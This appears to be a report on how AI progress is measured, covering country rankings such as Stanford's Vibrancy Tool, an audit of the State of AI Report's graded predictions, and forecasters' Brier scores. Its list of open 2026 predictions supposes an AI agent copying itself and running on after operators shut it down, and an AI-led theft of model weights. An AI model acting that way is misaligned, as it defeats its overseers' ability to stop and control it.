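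*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, avoids part of the problem by sorting reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracking each theme's share of the coverage. A general increase in AI news doesn't change these shares. But a theme's share can still fall because editors have lost interest in it, even if as many people are harmed as before. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which depend less on what newspapers choose to cover.

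## Turning many indicators into a ranking of countries

Different countries can rank first depending on whether one counts models, papers, patents or dollars. A composite index combines such indicators into one score for each country and ranks countries by that score. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website, scores 36 countries this way on their AI activity, development and impact. LatestLY's *Global AI Race* (2025) gives the leading scores in the newest ranking as 78.6 out of 100 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India.

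Stanford once avoided publishing a single ranking of countries. Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reproduces what appears to be an earlier description of the tool, in which Stanford called single rankings "notoriously tricky" and left readers to choose their own settings. Stanford relaunched the tool with a default ranking in November 2024. Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, still told ZDNet Korea in an interview that the Index gives countries no overall rank and that South Korea's position depends on the indicator (Kim, 2026, *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*). That is true of the annual report, but the Vibrancy Tool, which the report invites readers to use, ranks South Korea fourth.

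### From indicators to a score

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain the calculation. Indicators come in different units, such as dollars, patents and megabits per second, so Stanford first rescales each one to run from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

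It then takes a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × rescaled value) ÷ sum of weights

Stanford averages twice. It combines indicators into themes, which it calls pillars, and then combines the pillars into the final score.

An invented example with three countries and two indicators shows how much the weights matter.

| Country | AI investment | Rescaled | AI papers | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
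| A | $50 billion | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| B | $40 billion | 75 | 40,000 | 60 |
| C | $10 billion | 0 | 60,000 | 100 |

Each of these three sets of weights puts a different country first:

| Weights for investment and papers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 80 | 72 | 20 |
| 6 and 4 | 60 | 69 | 40 |
| 2 and 8 | 20 | 63 | 80 |

Rescaling can also change the order. Suppose a fourth country joins, with $410 billion of investment and 30,000 papers, and the weights stay at 8 and 2. Country A's rescaled investment falls from 100 to 10 and B's from 75 to 7.5. The scores become 8 for A, 18 for B and 20 for C, which reverses their order even though nothing in those countries has changed.

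In the real data, the United States is a country like that. Its private AI investment in 2023 was $67.22 billion, and China came second with $7.76 billion. After rescaling, the United States gets 100 and China no more than 12, with the other 34 countries below that. The indicator therefore separates the United States from the rest but barely separates the rest from each other. Rescaling also means that a country's score can fall while its AI industry grows, if the leader's grows faster.

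### What Stanford counts, and how much

The 2024 edition used 42 indicators in eight pillars.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of score | What it mainly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, models, GitHub projects |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Supercomputers, semiconductor exports, internet speed |
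| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | National AI strategy, AI laws, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Papers submitted to six conferences |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | Degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Amount and tone of social media discussion |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers |

Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and Stanford used the median. The team thought education and responsible AI were important but gave them low weights because the data were poor. Responsible AI's weight of 2, a fifth of research's, therefore understates how important the team thought it was.

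An indicator's share of the whole score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the score. Oddly, internet speed counts for slightly more than private AI investment. Internet speed has 8 of the 37 points in the infrastructure pillar, or 3.7% of the score, while private AI investment has 10 of the 63 points in the economy pillar, or 3.6%. Internet speed probably counted for even more in 2023, because Stanford had no semiconductor export data for any country that year, and it divides a missing indicator's weight among the others. If it did so within the pillar, internet speed made up 5.1% of the score.

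Any country with a national AI strategy gets 4.4 points, whatever the strategy contains. France came sixth in 2023 with 22.54 points. Without those 4.4 points, it would have had 18.14, just behind Singapore in tenth place.

### Missing data and population

When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford fills the gap with the median for all countries that year, which helps countries whose true figure is lower and hurts those whose true figure is higher. Stanford normally requires a country to have data for 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years. It made exceptions for Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because it considered them strategically important, but it advises caution about their results. Russia had data for only 55% of the indicators in 2023.

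The default ranking also favours large countries. Going by Stanford's weights, about three-quarters of the score comes from indicators that tend to rise with a country's size, such as the number of papers or the amount of investment. Users can switch to figures per person, which changes the order. On that basis, Luxembourg came first in 2023 with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

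Per-person figures have the opposite bias. One AI law can cover half a million people or a billion, so dividing the number of laws by population favors small countries. Some indicators in the default ranking, such as growth in AI hiring, are already rates. These indicators helped Luxembourg come within a point of China on Stanford's separate economic index for 2023, which doesn't adjust for population.

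### The latest ranking

Stanford released the current edition of its Global AI Vibrancy Tool on 24 November 2025, with data up to 2024. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) mention a "streamlined indicator set" in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) lists seven pillars, with talent apparently replacing education and diversity.

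| Rank | 2023, as published in 2024 | 2024, as published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States (70.06) | United States (78.60) |
| 2 | China (40.17) | China (36.95) |
| 3 | United Kingdom (27.21) | India (21.59) |
| 4 | India (25.54) | South Korea (17.24) |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates (22.72) | United Kingdom (16.64) |

According to Daily Excelsior, India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, while Britain rose from sixth to fifth. But Stanford had originally ranked India fourth and Britain third for 2023, and seems to have recalculated that ranking with the new indicators. If so, the change of method lowered Britain's 2023 rank by three places, and real changes over the next year raised it by one. Measured against the original ranking, India rose one place rather than four.

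In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI promised to update the tool by the end of the year. In early December 2026, its website still showed the 2025 edition, so the newest ranking does not cover 2025 or 2026.

### Two other rankings

The Global AI Index, published by the British news company Tortoise Media, ranked 83 countries in its fifth edition in September 2024. According to SecurityInformed (2024), it combines a country's total AI capacity (scale) with its capacity relative to its population and economy (intensity). Stanford publishes separate rankings for the two. Tortoise's index uses 122 indicators, according to Voronoi, covering talent, infrastructure, the operating environment, research, development, government strategy and business. Not all of them are specific to AI.

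Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how well prepared the governments of 195 countries are to use AI and help it spread. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators on subjects such as policy, infrastructure, use in public services and resilience. A country can do well on parts of the index without a large AI industry. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reports that Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, as did Britain, Serbia and Australia, although it ranked 51st overall.

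Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies Stanford's tool as a measure of the supply of AI, Oxford Insights' index as a measure of demand, and Tortoise's as a measure of both. The United States comes first in all three.

China's position varies much more. Stanford puts it second, while Oxford Insights put it sixth in 2025, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025). The gap was far wider for 2019, with China second in Stanford's tool but 20th in Oxford Insights' ranking, even though Chinese authorities were already using AI in public services. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019) attributes the low rank largely to missing data. The remaining gap probably exists because Oxford Insights measures how well prepared governments are, and a huge output of papers and patents is weak evidence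 of that.

A Chinese index puts China much closer to the United States than Stanford's does. Liu (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, describes the latest edition, in which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, working with Peking University, ranks 46 countries. The United States scores 78.44 points, almost the same as in Stanford's index, but China scores 60.49, about 24 points more than Stanford gives it. In the Chinese index, the American lead shrank from 22 points in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In Stanford's published scores, it grew from 30 points in 2023 to 42 in 2024, although the change of method accounts for an unknown part of that increase.

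Each institution's result is more favorable to its own country. The choice of indicators could be enough to explain this, even if neither institution distorted any data. For example, the Chinese index includes patents per person and activity in open-source projects, and China narrowed the gap by more than ten points on both.

### Objections and replies

Critics of composite indices have long argued that the weights are arbitrary, and the people who make AI rankings largely concede this. In *On the Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (2020), Mousavizadeh, speaking for Tortoise's index, describes its weights as "subjectively constructed". Tortoise consulted experts until they reached a consensus, and then tested the weights. Consensus makes an eccentric choice less likely, but there is no single correct answer, because how many patents should count as much as one AI law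 depends on why someone wants to compare countries.

Stanford's main reply is to let users set the weights themselves with sliders. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), research director Vanessa Parli presents this as unique among national AI indices. The sliders are useful to a ministry official who cares mostly about research and has time to use the website, but they help newspaper readers less, because those readers see the default ranking. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, for example, reports India's default position. The sliders also don't change the rescaling or the median values used for missing data.

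The choice of weights matters least at the top of the ranking. The United States came first in 2023 on each of Stanford's three narrower indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement, so only an unusual set of weights would move it from first place. But only nine points separated third place from tenth that year, and South Korea led Britain by 0.6 points in the 2024 ranking. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can reorder countries with such close scores. They also plan to add averages over three or five years so that one unusual year has less effect.

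An index also counts the same strength more than once when its indicators overlap. Stanford counts a country's supercomputers and also adds up their computing capacity, using the same public list for both. These two indicators made up about 12% of the 2023 score, if Stanford redistributed the weight of semiconductor exports within the pillar. The conference papers in the responsible AI pillar also overlap with the research pillar, which is one reason Stanford gave responsible AI a low weight. A statistical technique called principal component analysis can reduce double counting by setting weights according to how indicators vary together, but Stanford decided against it because the results are harder to interpret.

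Language also biases the ranking. The education pillar counts only programmes taught in English, which favours Britain over France or Japan, and Stanford's data on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) come mainly from English-language sources. Rankings can also miss activity in poorer countries, where more of the economy is informal and people go online mostly by phone. Stanford is looking for better data and meanwhile gives indicators with weak coverage less weight, which limits the bias but makes education nearly irrelevant to the ranking.

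The OECD does not rank countries on its observatory, as Fattorini and colleagues noted in 2024. It has, however, set out plans for an AI index with a method that governments would endorse. Their agreement would give the index authority, but they would be negotiating over the formula that determines their own ranks.

None of the specialist groups is known for a comparable ranking. Epoch AI supplies Stanford's tool with counts of notable models, but it usually compares countries on one quantity at a time, such as how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Its Capabilities Index combines many test scores without expert weights, but that method would suit countries badly because it relies on the scores reflecting a single underlying ability. Such an ability is much less plausible for a mixture of patents, laws and internet speed than for AI models.

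## The State of AI Report's yearly predictions and their record

Every edition of the State of AI Report ends with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, Nathan Benaich and his co-authors grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, and give a short reason. They have graded 69 predictions so far, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

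### The record by year and topic

The State of AI Report (2026) explains its rules in an audit on its website. Each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. A prediction is graded "partial" if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. The report promises never to edit a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict. It concedes that grading its own work involves judgement, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

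| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | Hit rate | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20% | 45% |
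| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 | 48% | 57% |

The high score for 2019 comes from only six predictions, most of which had extra time to come true. Benaich's *Full Reference for LLMs* dates that edition to 28 June 2019 and the next to 1 October 2020, so the predictions were graded after 15 months instead of 12.

The 2025 edition had the fewest hits. Of the 59 earlier predictions, 53% were hits. If each of the ten predictions for 2025 had the same chance, two or fewer would come true about 4% of the time. One such year in eight is not very surprising, and the 2025 predictions may have been harder.

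The State of AI Report has also sorted the predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions by topic. The table leaves out one prediction about university degrees (a hit) and one about programming tools (a miss).

| Topic | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | Hit rate | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 70% | 75% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
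| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Media | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 56% | 63% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 38% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 38% |

The State of AI Report concludes that its predictions about technology and those who build it are more accurate than its predictions about dealmakers and governments. The evidence for the claim about governments is thin, because policy predictions scored higher than research predictions and only the four geopolitics predictions did badly. Policy and geopolitics predictions together scored 55%.

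The evidence about dealmakers depends partly on how predictions are categorized. A failed prediction about investment in humanoid robots counts under industry. Moving it to investment would raise the success rate for industry predictions to 83% and lower the rate for investment predictions to 30%.

### Generous grades

The State of AI Report's public scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), lists every prediction with its grade and the reason for that grade, so readers can check the evidence against each prediction's own conditions. The evidence falls short of those conditions for at least six of the 33 predictions graded as hits.

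The most serious case is a 2023 prediction about inference chips, which run AI models after training. Manifold's *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, a page on a play-money prediction market, preserves the original wording, in which a large AI company "acquires" a company that makes such chips. A year later, Benaich and Chalmers printed the prediction as "acquires or builds" and graded it correct. Their evidence was that OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums for chips, and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were still developing their own.

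None of that is an acquisition. Google had been making its own AI chips since 2015, so the broader version predicted little that hadn't already happened. The scorecard notes the change in brackets but still displays the new wording and counts the prediction as a hit, despite the promise never to edit. On his page for the following year's predictions in *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) explains that keeping the original thresholds prevents their replacement by "a broader claim that is easier to satisfy after the fact", which describes the chip prediction well.

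Another 2023 prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. Benaich and Chalmers graded it correct because "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, had "already" done this, and because another AI song had reached number 27 in Germany. But "Heart on My Sleeve" came out six months before the prediction, and streaming services removed it within days. Reaching number 27 in Germany does not meet either of the prediction's conditions.

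Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20 of the Billboard* is further evidence against the grade. Forecasters gave a 26% chance that an AI-created song would reach the top 20 before 2027, and the page lists AI songs reaching the middle of the Hot 100 in 2025 as a reason for a higher estimate. If an AI song had already made the top ten, the page would probably have cited that instead.

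In 2021, the State of AI Report predicted that small models combining transformers and convolutional networks would match the best accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters. The best model at the time, CoAtNet-7, scored 90.88% with 2.44 billion parameters. The report graded the prediction a hit because Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% with 475 million. MaxViT was therefore less accurate than CoAtNet-7 and about five times smaller, rather than ten. Under the report's own rules, a model that approaches a threshold without crossing it earns the prediction a partial.

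Three more hits fail in similar ways:

- In 2021, the authors predicted that AI agents trained with transformer-based simulations would surpass human performance in large, rich games. Their evidence is that two systems "make progress in this direction".
- In Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, a leading language model was to learn from ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Chinchilla's training used 1.4 trillion tokens and GPT-4's reportedly used 13 trillion, which is 9.3 times as many. Benaich and Chalmers admitted a year later that "we don't know for sure".
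- Also in 2022, new audio tools were to attract over 100,000 developers. Two companies claimed more than a million users each, but most users of a voice generator are probably not developers.

Four other hits are debatable. In 2020, the State of AI Report predicted the first language model with 10 trillion parameters, and it later cited Microsoft's demonstration of training at up to 32 trillion parameters. Microsoft was testing software for spreading a huge model over many chips, and did not produce a finished model of that size.

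The State of AI Report predicted in 2022 that "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" would receive more than $100 million, and later counted the prediction as correct because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, but the 2021 report had described it as a possible "third pole of AGI research", which is closer to what investors were paying for.

For 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that an app made by someone with no coding ability would go viral. It cited Formula Bot, a spreadsheet helper that seems to have had its rush of 100,000 visitors in 2022.

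The fourth debatable case, one of the two hits for 2025, is the prediction that a major AI lab would return to publishing frontier models openly "to win over the current US administration". The scorecard first cites Poolside, which few people would call a major lab and in which Air Street holds a stake. It also cites NVIDIA, which is mainly a chipmaker, and Reflection, which had only committed to releasing a model. It mentions major labs' support for open models in the United States, but gives no evidence that any lab returned to open release for political reasons.

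### Harsh grades and a recount

The State of AI Report has also graded itself harshly. In 2022, it predicted that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). NVIDIA invested in several, including Cohere, Inflection and Adept, which surely satisfies the prediction, but the report gave itself only partial credit because NVIDIA had not picked one.

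The State of AI Report graded its 2023 prediction about funds that lend money for AI chips a miss, saying that nobody had yet taken "the debt route". But in May 2024 Blackstone and other investment firms arranged $7.5 billion of debt for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out such chips. A partial grade would have been fair, since the lenders provided the debt but didn't set up the kind of dedicated fund the report had described.

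The prediction of a larger successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could play games and control a robot arm, was also graded harshly. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) marked it as a miss and reported no disclosed research along these lines. But the same edition presents RT-2, a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. RT-2 had up to 55 billion parameters, far more than the 10 billion predicted. The prediction required reinforcement learning, and RT-2 learned from examples instead, but so did Gato.

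The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the grading of the 2024 predictions "tough but fair" in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025). He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as saying that the self-assigned score of five out of ten could have been seven or eight.

Mowshowitz's post also raises questions about the two promises. He lists two 2024 predictions, on foreign state investment in an AI lab and on the EU's AI Act, as graded "No", but the scorecard now grades both as partial. He may have counted partials as misses, since Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) gives only the total of 5/10. He also quotes a 2025 prediction as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation", while the scorecard's version requires the Supreme Court to find the order unconstitutional, which is harder to satisfy. He probably didn't paraphrase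 it, since his wording of the other nine predictions matches the scorecard.

A stricter recount that removes the six clear failures from the hits and adds the NVIDIA prediction gives 28 hits out of 69, or 41%. Removing the four debatable hits as well leaves 24, or 35%.

The score that gives partials half credit changes less, because most of the failed hits become partials. The chip and song predictions become misses, and the debt and Gato predictions become partials. The 2023 State of AI Report also predicted an investigation into a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 American election. The authors graded this a partial, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time", but nothing had happened, so it should be a miss unless they update it. With all these changes, the score falls from 57% to 53%, or to 50% if the four debatable hits become partials.

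Chance matters about as much as the grading. For a hit rate p based on n independent predictions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 69) ≈ 0.12

So the published record is compatible with an underlying hit rate of about 36% to 60%. The real uncertainty is larger because the predictions are not independent. For instance, a boom in AI investment can determine whether several of one year's predictions come true.

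### How hard were the predictions?

Whether 48% is a good result depends on how likely the predicted events were. If their average chance was 30%, someone who picked such events without special insight would expect to get about 21 of 69 right, and 33 would be impressive. If it was 60%, they would expect about 41, and 33 would be poor.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an extreme example of the problem, a forecaster who is right every time by predicting only that the sun will rise. The usual remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions, which is impossible here because nobody else made the State of AI Report's predictions over the same years.

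Some of the State of AI Report's hits were easy. In 2019, the report predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The highest figure it later found was Waymo's 1.45 million, about a tenth of the threshold. In October 2020, it predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. It graded this a hit a year later, while the deal was still under investigation. NVIDIA had said from the start that it expected to need about 18 months, so the deal was never likely to close within twelve. The report deserves credit because the two sides abandoned the deal in February 2022, but it had graded the prediction before the outcome was known.

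The State of AI Report argues that a coin toss is the wrong standard because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". This is a good defence of most of the list, but at least five predictions were for roughly no change. These were the ones about self-driving cars and Arm, and the predictions that deep learning would keep dominating, that global AI governance would make little progress, and that NVIDIA's rivals would fail to weaken its position. Four of these were hits and one was a partial hit. Without them, the hit rate is 45%.

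The State of AI Report doesn't state how unlikely each predicted event seemed, so its authors can claim credit for difficulty after the fact. Its *The Calls We Got Right* names the 2024 prediction that an openly available model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests as the report's hardest success, but Mowshowitz called the same prediction easy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such a model about three months after the prediction.

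Readers disagreed about the 2025 predictions before anyone knew the results. DeepLearning.AI wrote in its review, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, that they "mostly seem like matters of course", while Mowshowitz called them "aggressive". Only two of the ten came true, so Mowshowitz seems to have been right.

The authors' other defence is that they publish their reasons. This is a strength, since most of the recount above relies on evidence they printed themselves.

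They also write longer accounts of some failed predictions. For 2024, they predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies lacked products that customers wanted. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to about $3 billion. The company Figure raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. The forecasters had assumed that investors would wait for evidence of demand. They now treat commercial success and willingness to invest as separate questions, which should lead to better predictions.

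The State of AI Report sees a pattern of bad timing in its other misses. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The prediction was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The report accepts the miss because a prediction with a one-year deadline has to come true within the year.

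### The 2025 predictions and the Brier score

The 2025 edition is a rare case where the difficulty of the predictions can be estimated, because Mowshowitz published probabilities for all ten before the results were known. He asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for probabilities and added his own estimates for most of the predictions.

| Prediction, shortened | GPT-5-Pro | Claude Sonnet | Grade |
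|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and advertising to agents reaches $5 billion | 18% | 8% | Miss |
| A major lab returns to open models to win over the US administration | 22% | 25% | Hit |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 36% | 15% | Partial |
| A deepfake or AI-agent attack triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | 25% | 12% | Partial |
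| A game generated in real time by AI is the most watched on Twitch | 14% | 3% | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | 25% | 20% | Miss |
| A film made with AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | 68% | 55% | Partial |
| A Chinese lab overtakes American ones on a major leaderboard | 74% | 60% | Hit |
| Opposition to data centres sways American elections | 23% | 18% | Partial |
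| Trump issues an unconstitutional order against state AI laws | 35% | 35% | Partial |

GPT-5-Pro's probabilities add up to 3.4 expected correct predictions, though Mowshowitz gives its estimate as 3.1. Claude Sonnet's add up to 2.5. The State of AI Report got two right in this edition, no better than either model's probabilities implied.

Probabilities also make it possible to calculate a Brier score, the standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy:

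Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5-Pro gave the Chinese lab prediction 74%, and it was a hit, so it adds (0.74 − 1)², or about 0.07. The model gave the film prediction 68%, which adds 0.68², or 0.46, if a partial counts as 0. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Over all ten predictions, GPT-5-Pro's average is 0.162 and Claude Sonnet's is 0.126.

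Someone who gave every prediction a 53% chance, the report's previous hit rate, would have scored 0.27, worse than either model. Claude Sonnet beat GPT-5-Pro mainly because it gave lower probabilities to events that did not happen, but ten predictions are too few to show that it is the better forecaster.

A disputed grade can still change the scores greatly. If the prediction about open models had been graded a miss, GPT-5-Pro's score would have improved from 0.162 to 0.106, and Claude Sonnet's from 0.126 to 0.076.

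The formula also cannot account for partial grades, which made up half of this edition's verdicts. Some were partial because Benaich published the verdicts on 8 October 2026, before the November elections that data centre opponents were predicted to sway. Critics of data centres had won primaries by then, but the final results were not yet known. The report's 2023 prediction about the American election had the same timing problem.

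The partial grade for the emergency debate is more generous. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026, but no attack had triggered the discussion, and the council had already held meetings on AI in earlier years. The partial grade for the film looks severe by comparison. The AI-made short *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote at the Frame Forward festival, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it after a backlash. The State of AI Report decided that this fell short of broad audience acclaim. For the scientific discovery, it cited three AI systems with reported discoveries but found no wide agreement that the results mattered.

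The prediction about a Chinese lab counts as correct under its wording, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on a major leaderboard in July 2026, but the model led only Arena's ranking for web development. Mowshowitz had settled on a probability of 40%, partly because the wording allowed for leaderboards other than the two it named.

The retailer prediction shows the value of deciding in advance what will count as evidence. The State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* quotes an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI influenced $262 billion of online holiday sales in 2025, about 20% of the total. It excludes this figure because the prediction required an AI agent to complete the purchase, not just recommend a product, and it grades the prediction a miss. It also acknowledges that nobody publishes figures for advertising aimed at AI agents, so half of the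 prediction had no obvious way to be confirmed.

### The nine open predictions

The 2026 edition has nine predictions for the authors to grade in autumn 2027. Public records should settle three of them:

- Visa or Mastercard introduces a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents.
- A US state passes a law that makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents.
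- An American regulator or stock exchange attributes an abnormal share price move to similar orders from many private investors' AI agents.

Two other predictions describe clear events that the people involved may keep quiet about. In one, an AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights (parameters) of a leading lab's closed model. In the other, an AI agent in use copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its operators shut down the original. If such an event happens but nobody reports it, the State of AI Report will presumably record a miss.

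Two of the predictions depend on someone running an experiment. In the first, an agent spends a month working for customers and then fails half as often on unfamiliar tasks, although its underlying model has not improved. In the second, an autonomous team of AI agents sets its own research agenda and outdoes human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. The State of AI Report doesn't specify the tasks, the human team or the measure of success, so a company could choose a favourable comparison and announce that it had succeeded.

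Benaich also predicts that American AI labs will launch "frontier cyberdefense products". This could easily come true, because labs can choose to call a product that. He adds that he sees no other way forward, which suggests that he considers it very likely. If he had given a probability, readers could have told this prediction apart from his riskier ones.

The ninth prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It names no test or system, and it is unclear whether the deadline is the next edition in October or the end of the year. The 2024 edition's glossary defined AGI as machines, not yet built, that would first equal and later surpass people at every mental task with economic value. If the authors apply that definition, they still have to decide who judges whether a system meets it and how many tasks the system may fail, so they could defend almost any grade.

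### A forecaster who gives probabilities

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, takes a different approach on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In December 2024, she answered a survey by Sage, a forecasting group, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on the risk categories that OpenAI uses for its models, one on AI companies' revenue and one on public concern about AI. Sage wrote the questions and later published the correct answers, so Cotra did not control the grading.

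She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. Her worst error was on revenue. She predicted that leading AI companies would reach a combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion by December 2025, but Sage put the result at $30.5 billion.

Numbers like these contain more information than a hit or a miss. Under the State of AI Report's system, a prediction that revenue would at least triple would have counted as a hit, without showing that the forecaster had underestimated revenue by almost half. Cotra could also look for the cause of her error, and she suspects that Sage's starting figure for 2024, $4.5 billion, was too low. A friend estimated $6.4 billion, which would make her predicted growth rate less wrong.

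For the end of 2026, she gave ranges as well as central estimates. She put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. If her ranges are well judged, about six in ten results should fall inside them. According to Benaich, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by late summer, so the result will probably be above her central estimate but inside the range.

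She also listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by then, such as organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and expected to be right about four of them. At 80% confidence, each correct forecast scores 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, and the Brier score is the average. Her score on these five forecasts would be 0.16 with four right, 0.04 with five right and 0.40 with two right.

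She thought AI probably would not manage five other tasks. One was writing from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. That forecast already looks doubtful, since Epoch AI's collection of open mathematical problems includes four that AI solved on its own.

Cotra is more precise than Benaich even about extreme outcomes. She gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI system would outperform the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed. She gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research, which she defined as the leading AI company being able to fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. No company will run that experiment, so someone will still have to judge whether the threshold has been met, but readers know what she meant and how likely she thought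 it was.

Her record is much shorter than Benaich's, with only eleven questions from one year. She will also use her own and her friends' judgement to settle some of the 2026 tasks.

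## Scenarios and borrowed forecasts at the OECD and the AI Index

The OECD and Stanford HAI both discuss the future, but neither makes predictions that a reader could later grade. In February 2026 the OECD published four scenarios for AI in 2030 without estimating how likely each was. The 2026 AI Index prints forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Most of the numbers behind both publications come from the specialist groups.

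### How the OECD built its scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written at the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), uses evidence available up to October 2025. It carries a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

They first reviewed research on what drives AI progress and whether it can continue. Much of the evidence that it can comes from Epoch AI. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power behind the largest training runs each year since 2010. Epoch AI projected that they could keep doing so until about 2030, when electricity supply would begin to limit them. That would allow a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. But people who worked on GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, suggested that extra size had brought smaller gains than before. Training models to reason works best where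 a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and the gains may not carry over to other work.

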